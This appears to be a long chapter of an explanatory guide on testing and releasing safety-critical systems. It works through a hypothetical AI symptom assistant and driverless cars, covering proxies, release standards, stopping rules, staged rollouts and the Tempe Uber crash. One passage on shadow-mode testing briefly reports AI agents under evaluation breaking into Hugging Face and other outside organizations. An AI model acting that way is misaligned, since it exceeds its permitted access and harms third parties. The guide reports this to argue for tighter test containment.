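A *proxy* is an outcome that testers measure in place of the one they care about. Kalra and Paddock's figures include about 71 reported injuries for every death. If that ratio also held for driverless cars, testers would need 3.9 million miles without an injury, instead of 275 million without a death, to show that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

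Waymo's results suggest that the share of injury crashes that are serious can differ between human drivers and an automated system. In its comparison, about 1 in 18 injury crashes among human drivers caused a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. There were three, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Estimating serious crashes from all injury crashes would therefore overstate the danger of Waymo's cars, but it could understate the danger of another system.

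The ratio may have changed because driverless cars prevent some kinds of crash better than others. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes that caused injury. Rear-end crashes, which may be milder on average, made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

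For the symptom assistant, an obvious proxy is misunderstanding the advice. Suppose the company hopes to show that at most 5% of people in an emergency misunderstand the advice, and that at most 2% of the people who misunderstand it stay at home. Multiplying the two gives the company's target of 1 in 1,000. The company can check the first number with a few hundred volunteers. To check the second, it needs 149 volunteers who misunderstand the advice and still seek help. If 5% misunderstand, finding 149 of them takes about 2,980 volunteers, almost as many as the full test. The proxy saves work only if the company already knows how often misunderstanding leads someone to stay at home. It also misses people who understand the advice but are too embarrassed to call.

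A proxy for safety can become misleading once developers try to improve it. Companies that test driverless cars with a safety driver often report *disengagements*, the times when a human takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating a fall in disengagements as proof of greater safety. Doing so could encourage companies to reduce disengagements without making the cars safer. Drivers may also intervene less because they trust the car more and pay less attention. Similarly, if the symptom company hires nurses and they correct fewer replies each month, the assistant may have improved or the nurses may have become less careful. Planting errors in the replies would help the company tell which.

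### Testing the same mix of cases as in real use

All these calculations assume that each kind of case occurs as often in testing as in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same software can fail rarely for one group of users and often for another, so a system has no single reliability.

Suppose the company tests 2,995 emergencies without a miss, but none involves a drunk user. If drunk users account for 5% of real emergencies and stay at home in one in ten of those, the assistant misses at least 5 emergencies per 1,000, five times its target. More tests with sober users would not reveal this. Even if the omitted kind of case makes up only 1 in 500 emergencies, missing all of them would push the miss rate to twice the target. The company needs separate evidence about such cases or has to exclude them from its claim.

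If a test includes every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, the company can correct the overall estimate with weights. The simple formula no longer applies, though, because a test with no misses in 2,900 easy cases and 95 difficult ones gives little evidence about the difficult ones. The upper bound on the miss rate for difficult cases would be about 3%, which is far too high to support the target if they make up half of real emergencies.

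Evidence from one place also transfers to another only as far as the two are alike. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a company's car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough for the claim there. If the company is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million miles there without a death. If it is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because its strong prior belief about the first city only partly carries over to the second.

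Failures can also come in clusters. If the assistant stops responding for an hour, everyone who has an emergency during that hour gets no response. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that consecutive failures require more testing afterwards than the same number of scattered ones. The company should therefore spread its test over many days and different levels of demand, instead of running all 2,995 cases in an afternoon.

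### When people adapt to the system

The formulas treat the failure rate as constant, but it can change even when the software doesn't, because people use a product differently as they get to know it. After getting good advice about 20 minor complaints, someone may stop checking the assistant's advice with a relative. Someone the assistant has twice sent to hospital unnecessarily may ignore it the third time.

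Suppose new users miss 1 emergency in 10,000, but people who have used the assistant for a year miss 3 in 1,000. A test with 2,995 emergencies among new users would have a 74% chance of finding no misses. But once experienced users accounted for 40% of emergencies, the overall rate would be about 1.3 per 1,000, above the target. Testing more new users would make the company more confident in a miss rate that no longer applied to its users as a whole.

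The company can partly allow for this by recording how long and how often each person has used the assistant, and by including experienced users. Before release, it could give volunteers a prototype for several months, with safeguards, and then test them with emergency cards. To show separately that experienced users meet the target, it would need another 2,995 emergencies from that group without a miss. Few companies could collect that many before release, since most people go years without a medical emergency.

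## Deciding to release

If the symptom company collects 2,995 emergencies without a miss, it has shown only that it meets its own target of fewer than 1 missed emergency in 1,000. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and the answer can depend on the standard they use.

### Four standards for acceptable risk

British law requires companies to reduce many risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case, the judge weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a translated warning would prevent harm that the symptom company values at £100,000, the company couldn't leave it out just because it costs £120,000.

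Another standard is *positive risk balance*, under which a product is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than whatever it replaces. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that in 2017 a German ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars, and that the German car industry has followed it since.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares driverless cars with careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

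In the United States and the European Union, the usual standard is *absence of unreasonable risk*. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes an industry definition of unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit, so companies and regulators have to work out what society would accept.

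A regulator can combine these standards. A United Nations regulation on driverless cars, adopted in June 2026, requires manufacturers to show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Fewer deaths overall, but more among pedestrians

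Koopman and Widen quote another researcher, Goodall, on driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The cars save 900 lives on balance, yet Goodall thinks they may not be acceptable. The four standards lead to different answers:

| Standard | Are these cars acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes, because 900 fewer people die |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Not if the company could protect the pedestrians at a cost that isn't grossly disproportionate |
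| Careful and competent driver | Not if such a driver would have avoided hitting the pedestrians |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | It depends on whether society accepts moving risk from occupants to pedestrians |

Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject such a transfer of risk, especially if it falls on a vulnerable group. They also imagine cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses, in which case few people would find the lower total reassuring.

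The symptom company's target has the same weakness. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people with an emergency now stay at home, however well they speak English. With the assistant, the rate falls to 0.6 per 1,000 for most users but rises to 6 per 1,000 for those with limited English, who account for 5% of emergencies. Out of 100,000 people with an emergency, the number who stay at home falls from 200 to 87, so the assistant meets its target of fewer than 1 in 1,000. But among people with limited English, the number triples from 10 to 30. The company should therefore set a limit for each vulnerable group as well as for users overall.

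### Choosing what to compare with

A product can also look better overall because of what it is compared with. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical car with a new emergency brake and an automated driver. The brake prevents many crashes and the automated driver causes some extra ones, but the car still has fewer crashes than the older cars on the road. They call this a *risk subsidy*, because the brake's benefit hides the automation's harm.

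In data on one automated driving feature, early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, even though their cars were said to be much safer than the average American car. All of the symptom assistant's benefit might similarly come from a large button for calling an ambulance. The company could find out by comparing the assistant with a page that has only the button.

A British government consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), shows how hard it is to turn a comparison with human drivers into a test. The government considered requiring automated vehicles to have a set percentage fewer collisions than they do. It decided against this because the small trials expected in Britain wouldn't produce enough data and crash risk varies between types of road. It instead proposed ten principles, most of them about behaviour an examiner can observe, such as anticipating hazards and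 giving way to emergency services. One is that the cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

Observing behaviour lets assessors evaluate a car before it has driven millions of miles. But this works only if cars that drive carefully in the assessment also crash less often. The government would check this through yearly monitoring. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association.

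### When another week of testing is worth the cost

A company that meets its standard may still gain from more testing. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, published in 1988 by the statisticians S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows, gives a rule for deciding when to stop. The rule compares the cost of further testing, including the cost of delaying release, with the expected savings from finding faults before users do.

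Suppose a week of testing costs *f*, and finding a fault before release saves *c* compared with finding it afterwards. Testers find each remaining fault at a rate of *μ* per week. If *R* faults remain, they will find about *μR* of them in the next week, which saves *cμR*. They should therefore continue until the number of remaining faults falls to

*R* = *f* / (*cμ*)

Testers don't know *R*, so they have to estimate it from the number of faults they have found. If every fault is equally easy to find and testers find them independently, the share found after *t* weeks is about 1 − *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. After finding *k* faults, they can expect about *k* / (*e*<sup>*μt*</sup> − 1) to remain.

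For the symptom company, suppose that a week of testing costs £10,000, finding a fault early saves £20,000, including the harm to users, and the rate is 0.1 per week. The company should stop when about five faults remain. If it has found 14 faults in 14 weeks, it can expect 4.6 to remain, so it should release the product. But the same 14 faults lead to a different decision if faults are harder to find than the company believes:

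| Rate at which testers find each fault | Faults expected to remain | Expected saving from another week | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per week | 4.6 | £9,200 | Stop |
| 0.05 per week | 13.8 | £13,800 | Continue |
| 0.02 per week | 43.3 | £17,300 | Continue |

The company can estimate the rate from how quickly discoveries slow down, but 14 faults are too few for a precise estimate. Dalal and Mallows themselves called the assumption of a known rate crucial in *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software* (1990).

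The decision also depends on rare, severe faults. If one fault in 100 would cause £2 million of harm, the average saving from finding a fault early doubles to about £40,000. Even at the highest rate in the table, another week would then save about £18,300, so the company should continue testing. If the company has never seen such a fault, it has to guess how common they are.

Following the rule can also mean releasing a product with many known risks. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* simulates a program with 1,250 faults, where a day of testing costs as much as leaving five faults for users to find. Under the rule, testing stops after 82 days, with about 261 faults remaining. That may be sensible for a program that draws charts, but not for one that gives medical advice. The symptom company should therefore use the rule only after it has met its acceptance criteria, to decide whether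 to continue testing.

Counting faults is also awkward for a learning system, because retraining it to fix one fault can create others. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* instead proposes estimating how many failures will occur in use. Suppose the assistant will handle 10,000 emergencies a year, and two more months of work would cut its miss rate from 1 to 0.8 per 1,000. That would prevent two missed emergencies a year. But if 2 in 1,000 people with emergencies now stay at home without the assistant, the delay would add about 1.7 missed emergencies. Over several years of use, the extra work would still be worthwhile.

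### The argument that waiting costs lives

The same reasoning has led some researchers to argue for releasing driverless cars early. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to compare 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting didn't save more lives in the long term in any of the 500 futures.

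Most of the benefit the model predicts comes from assuming that the cars will improve. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Driverless cars covering 80% of the miles would prevent about 3,000 of those deaths a year if they were 10% safer, and about 27,000 if they were 90% safer. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. If developers could learn as much from simulation and small supervised fleets, early sales would help less. If the cars stopped improving soon after release, the early start would save far fewer lives than the model predicts.

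It would also be hard to know when cars had become 10% safer. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in Kalra and Paddock's report. A company that released its cars as soon as it believed they were slightly better could easily release cars that were slightly worse.

Koopman and Widen also object to who bears the risk. People on the road now would face any extra danger from immature automated cars, while much of the benefit would go to future road users. A pedestrian hasn't agreed to that exchange and may never ride in a driverless car. They cite a pedestrian's death in 2018 as a reason to worry about hurried development. A test vehicle killed her far earlier than the death rate for human drivers would suggest.

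Kalra thought the right time to release the cars was probably somewhere between when they were slightly better than the average driver and when they were nearly perfect. She warned that a public backlash after a single crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. Something similar happened to the driverless taxi company Cruise. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although the company claimed, based on its own data, that its cars were much safer than human drivers. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and says that neither he nor his companies influenced the research.

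Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes makes large improvements more credible than they were in 2017. But Waymo achieved that rate with a fleet it runs itself, after years of testing, so the rate isn't evidence for selling cars as soon as they are slightly safer than people.

The argument is weaker still for the symptom assistant. Waiting leads to deaths only if the assistant is better than what people do now, and in the Oxford study, people with a chatbot chose where to seek care no better than the control group did. Until a comparison shows a benefit, the company can't claim that delay is causing harm.

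### Putting the case for release in writing

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "adults who use the assistant for their own symptoms miss fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000". The company then divides this into smaller claims that it can support separately:

- The tests included every kind of emergency and user for which the company will release the assistant.
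- Volunteers' decisions in the tests predict what people do in real emergencies.
- The number of emergencies and misses supports the claimed rate.
- The company tested the same version that it will release.

Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. The company might have thousands of test results for the third claim but only a small field test for the second, and testing more volunteers wouldn't fix that.

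People who write a safety case may look only for evidence that supports release. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern, which they attribute to Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA. It helps to have someone else try to disprove each claim, and to include what they find in the safety case. Such checks matter more as regulators come to rely on safety cases. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts of the UN regulation relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

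### How Waymo decides

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it approves a new version of its driverless system. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve acceptance criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could interfere, and with what consequences |
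| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles |
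| Rules of the road | How reliably it follows traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How it performs in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve serious risks on time |
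| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks and leads to prompt action |

The criterion for vulnerable road users addresses interaction with people most directly. Collision avoidance tests also include pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's reference driver is unimpaired and watching the conflict, which makes it a stricter standard than the average human driver. The impeded progress criterion matters because a stopped car affects the people behind it. None of the twelve criteria is devoted to passengers or to the remote staff who assist the cars, although Waymo includes both in its wider analysis of operational risks.

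Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. Senior staff then judge the results together rather than combining them into a single score, which Waymo says nobody can yet do reliably for such different risks. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

The decision goes through three levels. The specialist responsible for each method reports the results and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or refuses the release. The board also decides where and how many miles the new version may drive, so it can approve a smaller release than planned.

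Waymo employees wrote this account, and it contains no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. But without targets, outsiders can't tell how much extra risk to cyclists the board would accept in return for fewer crashes overall. Favarò and colleagues also say that the twelve criteria aren't sufficient without sound engineering and safety management to support them. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that the industry hasn't agreed on how to determine readiness.

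Koopman and Widen had already criticized relying on total risk before this paper appeared, and Waymo's process addresses part of their criticism. Its separate criteria for vulnerable road users and traffic rules could reveal problems that a lower total crash rate would hide. But Koopman and Widen also want companies to follow published safety standards, and they want crash comparisons to include crashes that were someone else's fault. If driverless taxis brake unexpectedly and are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, those crashes are a safety problem even if the law blames the drivers behind.

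The other weakness is a lack of independence. Waymo's safety-case team is separate from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks its work for bias, but all of them are internal. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that third-party reviewers have fewer conflicts of interest but can lack access to important data, so a company that wants a useful review has to provide it. The researchers have tried their review method on only two systems and interviewed six experts about it. This is early evidence that the method can work, but not that it makes products safer.

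### A release checklist

Before releasing the assistant, the symptom company should be able to show that it has done the following:

1. It fixed its acceptance criteria before testing, including a limit on missed emergencies, a limit on needless ambulance calls and separate limits for vulnerable groups. If it later changed a criterion, it recorded who changed it, when and why.
2. It has evidence for every interaction that could cause serious harm. For each one, the record gives the number of different people tested, the failures, the upper bound and whether the test was controlled or in the field.
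3. It has listed the known gaps, such as drunk users or people who have used the assistant for a year. For each gap, it has either restricted the release or explained why the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. It has named one person who makes the final decision and can refuse. That person's bonus doesn't depend on the launch date, and they sign a statement of the residual risk they are accepting.
5. Someone outside the development team has reviewed the raw results, including failed rounds and excluded sessions. The company has answered the reviewer's objections in writing, and the decision-maker has read both.

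A company can complete the paperwork and still have stopped testing because it ran out of time. The clearest sign is that the launch date was fixed but the number of volunteers wasn't. Other signs are visible in the test records:

- The last few sessions were still revealing new serious problems.
- The company changed the advice after the final round and didn't test the new wording with people.
- Difficult cases moved from "to be tested" to "outside the operating conditions", but nothing stops users from bringing those cases to the assistant.
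- The share of failures that the team dismissed as test artifacts rose as the launch approached.
- The company tested the algorithm in full but cut the sessions with volunteers or nurses, which it had scheduled last.

A company that stops testing early can still use the results if it changes its claim to match. If it planned to test 2,995 emergencies and stopped after 1,500 without a miss, the upper bound is about 2 missed emergencies per 1,000, twice its target. The decision-maker can then postpone the release, limit it to a use for which that bound is acceptable, or pay to test the other 1,495.

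## Limiting the risk of tests in public

Some of the evidence that the symptom company needs can come only from people who are actually ill, and a mistake by the assistant could harm any of them. The company can't remove that risk, but it can decide how many people to expose before it learns more, who will be there to correct a mistake, and what will make it stop the test.

### Four stages of exposure

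Companies usually begin with tests that affect nobody and widen them step by step:

| Stage | People at risk | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Almost nobody, because no user sees the output | How the assistant handles real messages and heavy demand | What people do with its advice |
| Live use with a backup person | Users whose mistakes the backup misses | How people describe real symptoms and react to advice | Rare failures, and how people behave when nobody is watching |
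| Limited release | Users in the chosen group, and bystanders | How people use the assistant on their own | Rare failures, and problems that affect people outside the group |
| Wider release | All users and bystanders | Rarer failures, the effects of long use, and longer waits for ambulances | Failures that nobody follows up |

A company can also limit the conditions of a test instead of the number of people. The makers of the disinfection robot ordered their field tests by difficulty, from detecting a person while the robot stood still to disinfecting a whole room. Ortega and colleagues report that adding complications gradually helped the engineers cope with them. They also found that testing early in real surroundings narrowed the gap between prototype and product, which is a good reason to do some field testing early. The symptom company could start in one town, during the day, while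 a clinician is on duty.

### Why shadow mode can't show how people respond

The company could test the assistant in shadow mode by letting it read transcripts of calls to a nurse's advice line as they happen. The assistant would write its own advice, but callers would hear only the nurse. The company would learn how people with real chest pain describe it, how often the assistant disagrees with the nurse, and whether the assistant slows down at busy times.

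Shadow mode can't show how many people would ignore the assistant's advice, because nobody receives it. Suppose the calls include 100 emergencies and the assistant gives the right advice in 98 of them. The failure rate measured in shadow mode would be 2%. If 5% of people would ignore the right advice, about five more would stay at home, and the true rate would be close to 7%.

Conversations are also difficult to test in shadow mode because the assistant can't ask its own questions. If the nurse asks about breathing when the assistant would have asked about food, the rest of the transcript is a conversation the assistant wouldn't have had. The assistant may then give the right advice only because the nurse uncovered the decisive symptom. Similarly, if a driverless car's software would have braked earlier than the human driver did, a shadow test can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

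The company also has to decide what to do when the assistant flags an emergency that the nurse missed. Reading the log the following week would be too late to help the caller, but if a clinician reads it at once and phones the caller, the output is affecting someone and the test is no longer purely in shadow mode.

A test without users is safe only if the system can't act on the outside world. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations.

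### A doctor watching every conversation

Once a company has permission to involve patients, it can let them use the system while someone stands ready to step in. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at a primary care clinic in Boston of AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. One hundred patients each chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment.

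A doctor watched every chat through a shared screen. The doctors had instructions to stop a chat for any of four reasons:

- They were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The chatbot was causing the patient significant distress.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned until staff had read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked.

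The doctors didn't have to stop any of the 100 chats, but they added something themselves three times. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected a mistake about the date of an operation.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, so the upper bound on the share that would need stopping is about 3%. That figure combines two versions of the system, because the researchers switched to a faster model after 50 chats when replies were taking too long. Each version was tested in only about 50 chats, so its own bound is about 6%. These bounds cover only problems that the doctors recognized, and nobody planted errors to measure how many they would catch.

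The study provides little evidence about missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already judged that these patients didn't need emergency care. It also excluded people whose main language wasn't English, and participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Such restrictions are sensible for a first test with patients, but they limit what the results can support. They can also be hard to enforce, as when two patients turned out during the chat to have concerns that the study excluded, because the reason recorded for their appointment wasn't what they wanted to discuss.

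The clinicians who saw the patients at their urgent appointments also received the transcript beforehand, which could have been a further check. But in 16 of the 60 surveys these clinicians completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. A company that relies on a second safeguard should find out whether people use it.

### The backup driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how one safeguard after another failed.

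The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each switch. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. As a result, it didn't detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, the car didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car wouldn't brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the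 collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

People tend to pay less attention when a machine rarely fails, and Uber had weakened its protection against this. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one, which allowed it to run more vehicles. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, it found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

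The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It found that the state's weak oversight also contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Its operators sometimes encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and were trained for this, so Uber had good reason to prepare the software for it too.

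Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph instead of 45. Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person driving looked away from the road for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had found a way to stop the radars interfering with each other. The lower speed gave people more time to react and made any collision less severe, so it reduced the risk even if the software was no better.

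### A budget for missed emergencies

A company can set a *risk budget*, the expected harm it will accept in a stage of testing. Suppose volunteers go through 300 staged emergencies with the symptom assistant and no one chooses to stay at home. This result is better than real studies suggest, but it gives a convenient upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate.

The company then considers a test of 1,000 live consultations, which should include about 10 emergencies. If the miss rate is as high as 1%, it should expect one missed emergency for every ten tests of this size. If the test has no misses, the company will have a total of 310 emergencies without a miss, and the bound on the miss rate will fall only from about 1% to 0.96%.

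A clinician who reviews each case promptly can make the same budget go much further:

| Live test | Emergencies | Missed emergencies to expect at a 1% miss rate | Upper bound if the assistant causes no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 consultations without review | 10 | 0.1 | 0.96% |
| 10,000 consultations without review | 100 | 1 | 0.75% |
| 10,000 consultations, clinician catches 90% of misses | 100 | 0.1 | 0.75% |
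| 10,000 consultations, clinician catches 50% of misses | 100 | 0.5 | 0.75% |

The last column applies to the assistant without the clinician, so the company has to count all of the assistant's misses, including those the clinician catches. The clinician also has to ask users what they intend to do, because the transcript won't show it.

Small releases reveal common failures, not rare ones. The chance of seeing at least one miss, including those that the clinician prevents, depends on the assistant's true rate:

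| True miss rate | 1,000 consultations | 10,000 consultations | 100,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the assistant misses 1% of emergencies, ten times its target rate, a release with 1,000 consultations will still show no missed emergencies about nine times out of ten. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that most companies whose driverless cars are even close to the target for fatal crashes will see none in road tests.

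### Widening the release as evidence grows

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes widening the use of a new system as it builds up a safe record, while keeping the risk of mishaps acceptable throughout. Salako and Muhammad explain that the method ties each step to a cautious estimate of the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited period. Such an estimate takes less evidence to support than a claim about the system's whole lifetime.

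Software companies use a related method, releasing updates in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes an algorithm that uses the results so far to choose how many users receive the new version at each stage, so that the probability of exhausting a preset budget stays low.

The symptom company could apply a simple version of this idea. Suppose it allows 0.1 missed emergencies per stage, calculated at the current upper bound, and a clinician catches 90% of misses. After *N* emergencies without a miss, the bound is about 3/*N*, so each new emergency carries a risk of about 0.3/*N*. The next stage can therefore include *N*/3 emergencies:

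| Stage | New live emergencies | Total without a miss, including 300 staged | Upper bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 2 | 133 | 533 | 0.56% |
| 3 | 178 | 711 | 0.42% |
| 8 | 749 | About 3,000 | 0.10% |

The company would reach its target after eight clean stages, with about 270,000 live consultations. The risks allowed in those stages add up to 0.8 missed emergencies. Without the clinician, each stage could include only *N*/30 emergencies, so the company would need about 70 stages, with a combined risk of 7 missed emergencies.

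Passing one stage doesn't prove that the next is safe. An assistant that misses 1% of emergencies has a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without a miss and about a 10% chance of getting through the first two. The first live users also take part before there is any live evidence. Before each stage, the company should explain what protects the next group of users, rather than rely only on the absence of problems so far.

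### When live emergencies differ from staged ones

These calculations combine staged and live emergencies as if people missed both at the same rate. Suppose people miss fewer than 1% of emergencies when they read about them on cards, but 5% when frightened and in pain. Ten live emergencies would then have a 60% chance of producing no misses. In that case, the company would report a bound of 0.96% when the true rate was 5%. The expected number of missed emergencies in the 1,000 consultations would also be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

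The company should therefore also calculate the upper bound on the miss rate from live cases alone. Ten live emergencies without a miss give an upper bound of 26%, and 100 give about 3%. The company can also plan the first stage as if the miss rate were 5%, then use the lower rate only once live results support it.

More staged cases can't fully make up for a lack of live ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a driverless-car example with a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 and an assessor who is 90% confident that the new setting is no worse than the old one. After 200 failure-free cases in the new setting, the assessor's confidence in the car is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free cases from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%. More old cases would add little, because they don't show whether the two settings are alike.

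### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a test is running, people can always find a reason to continue. They might attribute a missed emergency to an unusual patient or to a user who ignored a clear warning. The company therefore needs to write its stopping rules before the first consultation.

One rule should be that the company pauses and looks for the cause after even one case in which someone misses an emergency, or would have missed it without the clinician. Suppose the clinician catches a share *c* of misses, and the company stops as soon as she catches one. The expected number she fails to catch before then is at most (1 − *c*)/*c*. With a catch rate of 90%, that is 0.11, however bad the assistant is. With 50%, it is 1. This protection fails if the clinician overlooks the same kinds of emergencies as the assistant, because those misses won't trigger a pause.

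A pause doesn't show that the assistant's miss rate is too high, since even an assistant with half the target rate would have a 74% chance of at least one miss over the eight stages. The company also needs a rule for distinguishing bad luck from a dangerous miss rate, and applying an ordinary statistical test every week won't provide one.

As in the comparison with a control group, repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm, from 5% with one check to about 25% with 20 equally spaced checks. To keep the risk at 5% over five checks, the company can require at each check a result that would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time. It can instead start with a very strict threshold and relax it later, but that delays the response to early signs of harm. For a safety check, accepting more false alarms may be better, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

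*Sequential tests* allow for repeated looks from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a well-known one in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The symptom company could use it to compare an acceptable miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with a dangerous one of 1 in 100:

1. It starts with a score of 1.
2. After each miss, it multiplies the score by 10, because a miss is ten times as likely at the dangerous rate.
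3. After each emergency without a miss, it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, because that outcome is slightly less likely at the dangerous rate.
4. If the score reaches 19, it stops the test. If the score falls to 1/19, it rejects the dangerous rate. These limits keep the risk of each kind of error at about 5%.

Under this rule, the company stops if the second miss comes within the first 185 emergencies, the third within 440 or the fourth within 696. It rejects the dangerous rate after 326 emergencies without a miss. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 0.92%, which is too high to show that the assistant meets its target. A single miss never stops this test, so the company also needs the rule about single events.

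Whatever its rules, the company can't respond to a failure it hasn't heard about yet. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 consultations a day without a clinician, and staff phone users a week later. By the time the first calls reveal a problem, the assistant will have handled about 70 more emergencies. At a miss rate of 1%, it would miss an average of 0.7 of them, seven times the budget for a stage. The company should therefore limit how many people can use the assistant while it waits for the first results.

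The company also needs a safe way to switch the assistant off. If the service shuts down while someone is describing chest pain, that person may lose minutes looking for help elsewhere. Before the release, it should test a shutdown procedure that tells users with chest pain to call an ambulance and connects the others to a nurse.

### Independent monitoring boards

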